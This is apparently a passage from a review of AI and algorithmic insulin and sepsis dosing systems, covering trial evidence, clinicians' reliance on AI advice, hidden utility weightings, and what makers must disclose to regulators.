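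Christchurch adopted the new model as standard care, and an abstract in *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine 2020* (2020) reports on the first 200 treatment episodes. In the median episode, 81% of readings were between 80 and 145 mg/dL. Only 0.3% of all readings were below 80, and no patient had a reading below 40.

A rate of 0.3% is far below the 5% that STAR allows. The caps on insulin may have kept doses lower than the risk limit required, or the forecasts may still overestimate the risk. Either way, some patients could probably have had more insulin without breaching the limit. The absence of severe lows is encouraging but proves little, because if the true rate were still 1.5%, as in the earlier STAR patients, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 200 episodes. The audit had no control group and did not report deaths.

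Taking fewer readings would save nurses time but add some risk. In *Risk and reward*, Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues (2020) simulated 681 episodes with up to six hours between readings instead of three. Readings fell from 12 a day to 8, and severe lows occurred in 19 episodes instead of 14. Deciding whether that trade-off is acceptable would require a value judgment even with a better forecast.

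### RL-DITR and its 16 patients

RL-DITR doses insulin for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built it from the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai instead of starting with equations. Its *patient model* predicts glucose at seven points in the day, before and after meals and at bedtime, for a proposed series of doses. Its *policy model* proposes the doses and improves by trying them on the patient model. Training also penalises the policy for departing from what clinicians did, much as the combined objective of Schürch and colleagues does.

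The patient model's average error was 38 mg/dL in patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data and 41 mg/dL in patients from elsewhere. Both errors are larger than the 32 mg/dL of Schürch and colleagues' model, though the patients and forecasts differ. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model predicts the effect of changing a dose. They found that patients had better glucose when their doctors gave doses close to the system's, but, as with the sepsis policies, a large difference between the doctor's dose and the system's may only indicate that the patient was hard to treat.

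The reward at each reading ranges from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues call it a Magni risk function, but its constants are Kovatchev's. The printed formula seems to have a misplaced bracket, since it would give the worst possible score to a perfect reading of 112 mg/dL. With the bracket placed as in Kovatchev's formula, the reward is about 1 at 112, close to 0 at 70 and 180, and −1 for everything below 70 or above about 219.

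On that scale, a glucose of 30 mg/dL is no worse than one of 69 or 220. In the earlier example, the average reward is −0.44 for 4 units and 0.23 for 8 units, so the larger dose scores higher. It would still score higher if its one low reading were 20 instead of 50. The penalty for departing from clinicians' doses may keep this flaw in the utility from affecting the system's choices, in which case the doctors' caution is compensating for it.

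Wang and colleagues then treated 16 patients for up to five days. Doctors reviewed every recommendation and accepted 90.2% of them. Between the first and last 24 hours, mean glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL (11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L), and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 70 mg/dL hardly changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%, and no patient had severe hypoglycemia.

The improvement is large, but the trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of it came from the algorithm. All 16 patients had come into hospital because their glucose was poorly controlled. There they ate standard meals at regular times, and doctors who were watching them closely would have adjusted their insulin anyway. Patients enrolled when their glucose is unusually bad also tend to improve by chance. As for safety, a treatment that caused a severe low in 17% of patients would still cause none in a group of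 16 about one time in 20.

### Controlled trials since

In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), Ying, Fan and colleagues from the same group made the missing comparison by randomly assigning 149 patients with type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals to five days of insulin dosing by the system or by senior specialists. Doctors could overrule the system but accepted 752 of its 760 recommendations, so the trial comes close to testing the algorithm alone.

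| | System | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time between 54 and 70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 139.9 | 144.4 |

After adjustment, time in range was 2.7 percentage points higher with the system (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to call the system noninferior if the interval excluded a loss of more than 6 points, which it did. The interval also includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that the system is better. Patients treated by the specialists did nearly as well, which suggests that much of the improvement in the 16-patient trial would have happened without an algorithm.

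A system that matches specialists with more than ten years' experience would still be valuable in hospitals that have no such specialists. But the trial took place on specialist wards and excluded patients with severe kidney disease or infections and those having surgery. These patients' responses to insulin are the hardest to predict. No patient's blood glucose fell below 40 mg/dL in either group, which for 75 patients is compatible with a true risk of up to about 4%.

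Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found seven, including the one by Ying and colleagues. None showed an increase in severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis with AI-assisted dosing. Rodrigues and colleagues call the systems safe, but they also note that the trials were small and short, which makes them poor at detecting rare harms. In one, six participants each spent a week using a small neural network that imitates an existing pump controller. That is enough to show that the network copies the controller faithfully, but not that either is safe.

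The comparison group also matters. HospiMedica's *CGM-Based Algorithm Enhances Insulin Dose Adjustment in Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) reports a randomised study in which a weekly dosing algorithm from the University of Virginia improved time in range compared with patients who adjusted their own insulin. It is easier to outperform unaided patients than a specialist, though many patients do adjust their insulin without help.

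### Automated insulin pumps

Unlike hospital systems, commercial insulin pumps change the dose without waiting for anyone's approval. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program predicts future levels, and the pump adjusts the insulin dose.

Control-IQ, the controller whose simulated records misled the forecasters discussed earlier, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard setting, it keeps the patient's programmed basal rate when the prediction is between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL. It gives more insulin when the prediction is above 160, less when it is below 112.5, and no basal insulin when it is below 70. If the prediction is above 180, it can add a correction dose of 60% of the standard calculated amount, at most once an hour.

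These thresholds serve as a utility function. The 60% rule implies that too much insulin is worse than too little, though the thresholds include no explicit ratio between the harms of low and high glucose. This is sensible because a pump can stop giving insulin but can't remove what it has already given. The lower threshold of 112.5 mg/dL is also the point of zero risk on the Kovatchev scale, and Kovatchev's group helped to develop the controller. Another commercial system, Omnipod 5, lets the user choose a target between 110 and 150 mg/dL, so the patient makes part of the value judgement.

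The main trial of Control-IQ, published in 2019, randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to the controller or to an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. Over six months, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the controller and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 was also slightly lower with the controller.

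This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Nobody in either group had severely low blood sugar, but one patient on the controller developed ketoacidosis after the insulin tubing failed. Adjusting the target wouldn't have helped that patient, because the insulin wasn't reaching the body. Six months is too short to show whether the extra time in range prevents damage to eyes, kidneys or arteries.

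*Automated insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (2025) reports that time in the target glucose range rose from 45% to 66% after patients started using an automated system, with one episode of severe low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention or from other changes in treatment.

### Two trials in which the lower target cost lives

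All the trials above assume that glucose closer to the target is better for the patient. NICE-SUGAR and ACCORD tested that assumption by randomly assigning patients to different targets and counting deaths.

NICE-SUGAR, which the first section introduced, enrolled 6,104 adults in intensive care and published its results in 2009. ACCORD enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. It set targets for glycated haemoglobin, a measure of longer-term average glucose. Its organisers stopped the intensive treatment early because of the deaths, after an average of three and a half years.

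| | NICE-SUGAR | ACCORD |
|---|---|---|
| Lower target | 81–108 mg/dL | Glycated haemoglobin below 6.0% |
| Higher target | 180 mg/dL or less | Glycated haemoglobin of 7.0–7.9% |
| Achieved with the lower target | 115 mg/dL | 6.4% |
| Achieved with the higher target | 144 mg/dL | 7.5% |
| Deaths with the lower target | 829 of 3,010 (27.5%) | 257 of 5,128 (5.0%) |
| Deaths with the higher target | 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) | 203 of 5,123 (4.0%) |

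That is about one extra death for every 38 patients in NICE-SUGAR and one for every 95 in ACCORD. Both results are barely statistically significant, so the true differences could be much smaller.

Low glucose is the obvious explanation for the extra deaths in NICE-SUGAR, but severe lows alone seem unlikely to account for all of them. In the intensive group, 6.8% of patients had a reading of 40 mg/dL or less, compared with 0.5% in the other group, so about four in ten of the additional cases would have had to be fatal. Low glucose could still explain all the extra deaths if milder lows, which were far more common, also killed patients.

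In ACCORD, 10.5% of the intensive group and 3.5% of the standard group had severe hypoglycaemia that needed medical help. In both groups, these patients were more likely to die than the others. Yet among them, the yearly death rate was lower under intensive treatment (2.8%) than under standard treatment (3.7%), which is hard to reconcile with hypoglycaemia being the main cause of the deaths. Frail patients are also more prone to both hypoglycaemia and death. In *Estimation of individual beneficial and adverse effects of intensive glucose control*, van der Leeuw, Visseren and colleagues (2016) cite a nearly threefold risk of early death after severe hypoglycaemia and caution that the link may not be causal.

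The drugs are another possible cause of the deaths. Doctors in ACCORD had to use more of them, and at higher doses, to reach the lower target. For example, 91% of the intensive group took rosiglitazone, which researchers later suspected of causing heart attacks, compared with 58% of the standard group. The investigators found no single drug that accounted for the deaths, but they had not assigned individual drugs at random and couldn't rule out a combination.

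The choice of patients may matter too. Tight control helped Van den Berghe's surgical patients, who received a lot of glucose through a drip, and extra insulin may help more in that setting. In ACCORD, the excess deaths occurred mainly among intensively treated patients whose glycated haemoglobin stayed above 7%, so the danger may have come more from pushing treatment harder in people who didn't respond to it than from low average glucose itself. ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes, used a slightly higher target of 6.5%, relied on a different drug, gliclazide, and found no increase in deaths.

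STAR's developers favour a fourth explanation. In *Risk and reward*, Uyttendaele and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes the episodes of low blood glucose in earlier trials to staff not following the protocols, and they argue that a well-designed controller could reach low targets safely. This argument is plausible for NICE-SUGAR, where such episodes were much more common with the lower target, but weaker for ACCORD, where such episodes explain the deaths less well. Evans and colleagues add that SPRINT reduced deaths by 25–40% among patients who stayed three days or more, but that figure comes from comparing patients before and after the unit changed its practice, and care may have improved in other ways. No randomised trial has shown that STAR saves lives.

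If low blood glucose caused the deaths, a controller with better forecasts might reach the same target safely. But if the drugs or the intensity of treatment caused them, even a perfect glucose forecast wouldn't help, because the harm would not show up in glucose readings. Neither trial quite reached its lower target, but both brought glucose much closer to it, and a system that rated patients by their average glucose would have scored the group with more deaths higher. Most specialists endorsed average glucose as a proxy, unlike the cost proxy in the simulations.

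### Who gains from intensive control

An average over thousands of patients can hide people who gain and people who lose. Van der Leeuw and colleagues used the ADVANCE data to estimate both effects of intensive control for each participant over five years. One statistical model predicted the risk of a major vascular event, such as a heart attack, a stroke or serious kidney or eye damage. The other predicted the risk of severe hypoglycaemia. They ran each model twice for every patient, once with intensive and once with standard treatment, and calculated

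net benefit = fall in risk of a vascular event − *w* × rise in risk of severe hypoglycaemia

where *w* is how bad a severe low is compared with a vascular event. For one 62-year-old man, intensive control lowered the first risk by 2.0 percentage points and raised the second by 0.5. He gains unless he thinks a severe low is more than four times as bad as a vascular event. For the average participant, the two changes were 1.3 and 1.1 points, so the break-even weight is only about 1.2.

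When *w* is 1, a severe low counts as much as a heart attack or a stroke, and 15% of participants would have done better without intensive control. When *w* is 0.5, the share falls to 1%, and below that everyone gains from intensive control. Most people who recover from a low within the hour would probably give it less weight than a heart attack or a stroke, but someone who lives alone or drives for a living might not.

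Van der Leeuw and colleagues compared intensive treatment for everyone with intensive treatment for only the 85% who were predicted to benefit, and the rates of vascular events and severe hypoglycemia did not differ significantly. The patients left out had little to gain or lose, and the models were only moderately good at predicting who would have an event. The estimates also relied on the assumption that intensive control cuts vascular risk by the same proportion in everyone, because the data showed no clear sign that the effect varied. They would therefore miss any large differences in how patients respond.

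The formula's first term also contains a value judgement, because it counts a death from a heart attack, a course of laser treatment for the eyes and a large rise in protein in the urine as one vascular event each. A patient who fears death far more than laser treatment would need a separate estimate for each. Van der Leeuw and colleagues did model death separately, and intensive glucose control lowered the predicted risk of death for every participant. In ACCORD, however, intensive control increased deaths. A doctor who applied the ADVANCE estimates to a patient like those in ACCORD could therefore recommend the more dangerous treatment, whatever weight the patient gave to low blood sugar.

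## Experiments on clinicians who receive the recommendation

Doctors accepted 90% of the system's recommendations in one of the two insulin trials where they could overrule it, and 99% in the other. Those figures don't show whether the doctors would have caught a bad recommendation, because the system may have made very few. To find out, researchers have given doctors advice that was sometimes poor or even dangerous. The most detailed experiments concern sepsis, where doctors choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors.

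### A sepsis system that does worse in complex cases

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026), Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues tested a system first on records and then on physicians. Every four hours, the system finds the 100 most similar moments in earlier patients' records and groups them by the treatment those patients got. It then recommends the treatment whose group had the lowest death rate in hospital. It chooses from twelve treatments, which combine four options for fluid with three for vasopressors.

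Some of these groups must be small. If eight of the 100 patients got a treatment with a true 20% risk of death, there would be a 17% chance that all eight survived and the treatment looked perfectly safe. Confounding can distort the death rates too, because doctors tend to give sicker patients more drugs.

Sivaraman and colleagues tested the system by applying weighted importance sampling to the records of 6,928 patients that were not used to train it. Survival counted as 15 points and death as −15, with small adjustments for changes in organ failure. The system's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). If the whole gain came from survival, there would be roughly ten fewer deaths per 100 patients. That seems implausibly large for a system whose recommendations matched the clinicians' decisions 90.5% of the time on vasopressors and 67.6%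 of the time on fluids.

They then repeated the estimate for four kinds of complex case.

| Type of case | Patients | System's score minus clinicians' | Change from other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal results in five or more categories | 1,465 | −2.98 | −6.00 |
| Plausible treatments that differ widely | 2,767 | −1.43 | −4.83 |
| Many plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 | −4.78 |
| Severe organ failure | 1,819 | 2.37 | −0.14 |

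In the first two rows, the system did significantly worse than for other patients. Chance could explain the gaps between the system and the clinicians in all four rows. Severe illness alone made little difference. The system did worse when the patient's signs were abnormal in many ways or pointed to very different treatments, which is when a doctor would most want advice.

### What 228 physicians did with the advice

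Sivaraman and colleagues registered the experiment's design in advance and wrote descriptions of six complex cases based on real patients. They recruited 228 US critical care physicians, 78% of whom rated themselves experts in treating sepsis. Each physician made treatment decisions for four to six cases, including one without advice as a baseline. Advice on the other cases came in the same format, chosen at random for each physician from three.

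| Format | What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Case description only | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | The treatment with the lowest estimated mortality | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | Two or three treatments with low estimated mortality | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | One to three treatments with the highest estimated mortality | 42.9% | 43.2% |

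A panel of five experienced intensive-care physicians decided which choices were "optimal". Without seeing the system's advice, they rated each of the 14 to 16 possible plans for a case from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A plan's score was the median rating, except for 28 of the 88 plans, where the ratings were more than three points apart and the panel agreed on a score after discussion. The highest-scoring plan in each case counted as optimal, and up to four plans could tie. In some cases the best score was only 5. The plan the panel rated highest may also differ from the one that would have saved the patient.

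Physicians who saw a single recommendation made the optimal choice more often than those who saw Options to Avoid, a statistically significant difference. They also did so nine percentage points more often than unaided physicians, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The experiment is therefore good evidence that physicians don't simply obey poor advice, but it only weakly supports the claim that the advice improved their decisions.

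The physicians did better than the advice largely by adjusting it. Only 26.8% of their decisions matched the single recommendation exactly, though this was higher than the 8.0% among unaided physicians. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a neighbouring plan, for example the same fluid with one more vasopressor. Such plans were optimal far more often than plans that differed more from the recommendation. Seven physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient, and one felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

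Adjusting poor advice worked here because a good plan was often next to the recommended one. If the recommendations had been further off, moving towards them could have led physicians away from a better plan. Physicians also accepted poor recommendations about as readily as good ones. With Options to Avoid, the share of physicians choosing a good plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1% when the system warned against it. The experiment had only six cases, so the formats might rank differently with other cases.

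Other experiments differ on how much clinicians rely on advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians made the same choice as a sepsis system 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% when they didn't. *Just Following AI Orders* found a stronger effect in an experiment on mental health emergencies. Clinicians and lay people showed no racial bias on their own, but they more often chose to send police to African-American people when given instructions by a biased program.

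One possible remedy is to withhold predictions that are probably wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinicians. Withholding inaccurate predictions reduced the harm from relying on them, but more patients who needed treatment then went untreated.

### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock ward in London, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, each physician chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen, and then chose again. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two called for extreme under- or overdosing, such as a steep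 increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The published summary gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, which also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The 92% figure is generous, since physicians asked for a senior opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation. By the stricter count, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

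These figures probably overstate how well doctors would catch bad advice on a real ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, and a third of the recommendations were unsafe, which gave doctors good reason to stay alert. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors stopped the same shares of safe and unsafe recommendations, 97% of those they stopped would be safe. Doctors who kept finding they had stopped safe recommendations might become less careful.

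Physicians changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. They changed the fluid dose by an average of 80 ml an hour after safe advice and 40 ml an hour after unsafe advice. For vasopressors, the average change was 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. The 0.08 change is substantial, because physicians' doses before any advice differed from the group's mean by only 0.04 on average. A few physicians may account for much of this change, and those who changed their doses most after unsafe advice tended to ask for senior help.

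Each physician had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse also tried three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe treatment to accepting it.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, report on the 19 of these physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked properly. They looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704, but nearly all of the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. Around it were four explanations:

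- how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most influential measurements
- the three past cases that had influenced the system most

Each explanation got 94 fixations on average when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations.

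Nagendran and colleagues question whether explanations protect doctors from bad advice. Their experiment can't answer this question because they showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so physicians couldn't have used the explanations to tell the two versions apart.

### Why a wrong utility may be harder to catch

None of these experiments distinguished errors in the forecast from errors in the utility. When the sepsis panel disliked a recommended treatment, the system may have misjudged the risk of death, or the panel may have cared about something besides whether the patient survived the hospital stay. The discussion of this difference below therefore rests mostly on argument rather than on experimental evidence.

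In the earlier example of the understaffed ward, doctors kept patients on 10 units of basal insulin. In the utility fitted to their decisions, low blood sugar is 31 times as bad as high blood sugar, though the doctors themselves would say five times. The system correctly forecasts lows on 1% of nights and highs on 60% with 10 units, compared with 3% and 20% with 14 units, and it recommends 10 units.

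A doctor who checks the forecast against the ward's records will find that it is right. The dose will also look right, because she and her colleagues usually give it. If the system instead recommended 60 units because of a bad extrapolation, the dose would look strange. If it wrongly predicted that 14 units would cause no lows, later readings would expose the mistake. But the readings can't contradict the number 31, because when the patient wakes up with high glucose, the system has already predicted that this would probably happen.

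A doctor who reviews one recommendation also can't see the harm, because it shows up only over many nights. Having the system withhold recommendations when its forecast is uncertain wouldn't help either, because it could be using the wrong utility even when the forecast is quite certain.

A doctor can catch some utility errors without knowing the utility, by comparing the recommendation with what she would do. This works well when the utility leads to a bizarre dose, as when the simulated system saved money by giving too little insulin. It works less well where competent doctors disagree. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different plans per case, so a recommendation that a wrong utility had shifted by one step would be hard to notice. The check works worst when the utility comes from the doctor's own habits, because the recommendation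 then tends to match what she would do.

Some evidence suggests that people don't question a system's values unprompted. The single-recommendation screen in the sepsis experiment presented the plan as the one with the lowest risk of death during the current admission. One of the six patients had pancreatic cancer that had spread to his liver, and he wanted treatment so that he could go home to his family. For him, a slightly lower risk of dying in the hospital might not be worth a longer stay. Of the 158 physicians who left comments, 23 asked for a causal explanation of the advice, but only three wanted the system to consider goals other than survival. Nobody had asked them about goals directly, so others may have had the same concern.

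In a laboratory experiment on economic choices, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*) asked people to predict what an AI system would choose on a user's behalf. On average, the predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what the system chose, and each person's predictions resembled their own choices. If doctors do the same, they will assume that a dosing system weighs lows and highs as they do.

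No published experiment appears to have changed a medical system's utility while keeping its forecast fixed and measured whether clinicians noticed. The closest, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), tested 121 lay people on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. It first measured each person's values. One AI adviser then recommended the option those values favoured but for different reasons, another gave reasons that matched the person's values but recommended the other option, and a third matched both. When people chose which adviser to ask, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, about ten percentage points more than the one that shared only their decision.

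So people do care about the values behind advice, at least when an adviser spells them out. However, the dilemmas had no forecasts to check, and they don't show whether doctors on a ward would notice values that nobody has stated. An experiment could show doctors the same patient and the same forecasts for 10 and 14 units, base the recommendation on a ratio of 5 for half of the doctors and 31 for the other half, and count how many in each group accept it.

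### Showing the trade-off

The simplest proposal is to show the predicted outcomes of each option. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, an earlier sepsis study by Sivaraman's group, found that clinicians could weigh several plans when they saw how the predicted risk differed between them and how often their peers chose each one. This information helped mainly when clinicians already thought more than one plan was reasonable. But in the later experiment, some physicians who got Options to Consider were frustrated to see conflicting treatments with similar estimated risks.

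Outcomes alone also don't show how the system weighed them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes a display that splits a program's total score for each action into components and draws a bar for each component, so users can see why one action scores higher than another. For the two insulin doses, the bars would show the following losses per night.

| Dose and utility | Loss from lows | Loss from highs | Total loss |
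|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units, a low is 31 times as bad | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 14 units, a low is 31 times as bad | 0.93 | 0.20 | 1.13 |
| 10 units, a low is 5 times as bad | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 14 units, a low is 5 times as bad | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

From the totals in the first two rows, a doctor can see only that 10 units scored better. With the separate losses, the doctor can also see that, for 14 units, a 3% risk of a low counted almost five times as much as a 20% risk of a high, and can object to that weighting. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), people who saw scores split in this way were better at judging which outcomes a program favored. The programs drove a simulated car and played Pac-Man, so the result may not carry over to a busy ward.

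The last two rows apply a second utility to the same forecasts, which reverses the recommendation. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) extends this to many possible trade-offs, calculating the best treatment rule for each and letting clinicians pick the rule that fits their own. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that researchers make this kind of comparison a main analysis before a system reaches clinicians. If small changes to the utility weights lead to very different treatments, the designers have not yet settled what the system should aim for.

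*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (2012) uses thresholds instead of weights. Clinicians state how large a difference in each outcome would matter, and the system offers several treatments when none is better overall. Suppose the thresholds are 10 percentage points for highs and 5 for lows. Then the system recommends only 14 units, because that dose reduces highs by 40 points and increases lows by only 2. If the threshold for lows is 1 point instead, the system offers both doses and leaves the choice to the doctor and patient. The thresholds are still a value judgement, but doctors may find them easier to discuss than a ratio of 31.

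A display could also give the break-even ratio, which requires no utilities. For the two insulin doses, it would show that 10 units is better only if one low night is worse than 20 high ones. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) translates risk thresholds in a similar way. If surgeons perform advanced surgery whenever the risk that a tumour is malignant exceeds 5%, they accept up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Most doctors could judge whether that seems reasonable. However, the ratio will be wrong if the forecast is wrong. If 14 units really caused lows on 5% of nights instead of 3%, the break-even ratio would be 10. None of these studies tested whether such a display helps clinicians to reject a bad dose.

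When a system gathers information before advising, its final recommendation can hide other effects of a badly chosen objective. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the example of a program that reviews repeat prescriptions and saves time by skipping questions, including the one about the patient's kidneys. A clinician who sees only "approve" wouldn't know that the program had skipped that question. The paper therefore recommends that such tools show what they asked, what information they still lacked, and whether other plausible findings would have changed their decision.

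### What makers have to disclose

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one condition is that health professionals must be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the law in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026).

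According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the intended use, the patients, the required inputs, and how they developed and validated the algorithm. A summary in the National Law Review adds data sources and known limitations. Neither list includes the objective or the weights it gives to different outcomes. A maker could include them in the description of the algorithm, but could apparently also omit them.

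The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the FDA's revised guidance lets exempt software give a single recommendation where that is clinically appropriate, whereas previously it had to give a list. Physicians in the sepsis experiment did best with a single recommendation. But according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA doubts that professionals can independently review advice on time-critical decisions, and it has not defined "time-critical". Vasopressor doses in sepsis would probably qualify, but a basal insulin dose for the coming night might not.

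The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems, which can include medical software, to record in their technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise for. That documentation is for regulators. The instructions that hospitals receive must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and help users interpret its output, but the Act doesn't explicitly require them to state the objective. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Even when they do, a maker could tell a regulator that its system counts a low as 31 times as bad as a high without telling the doctor who has to choose between 10 and 14 units.
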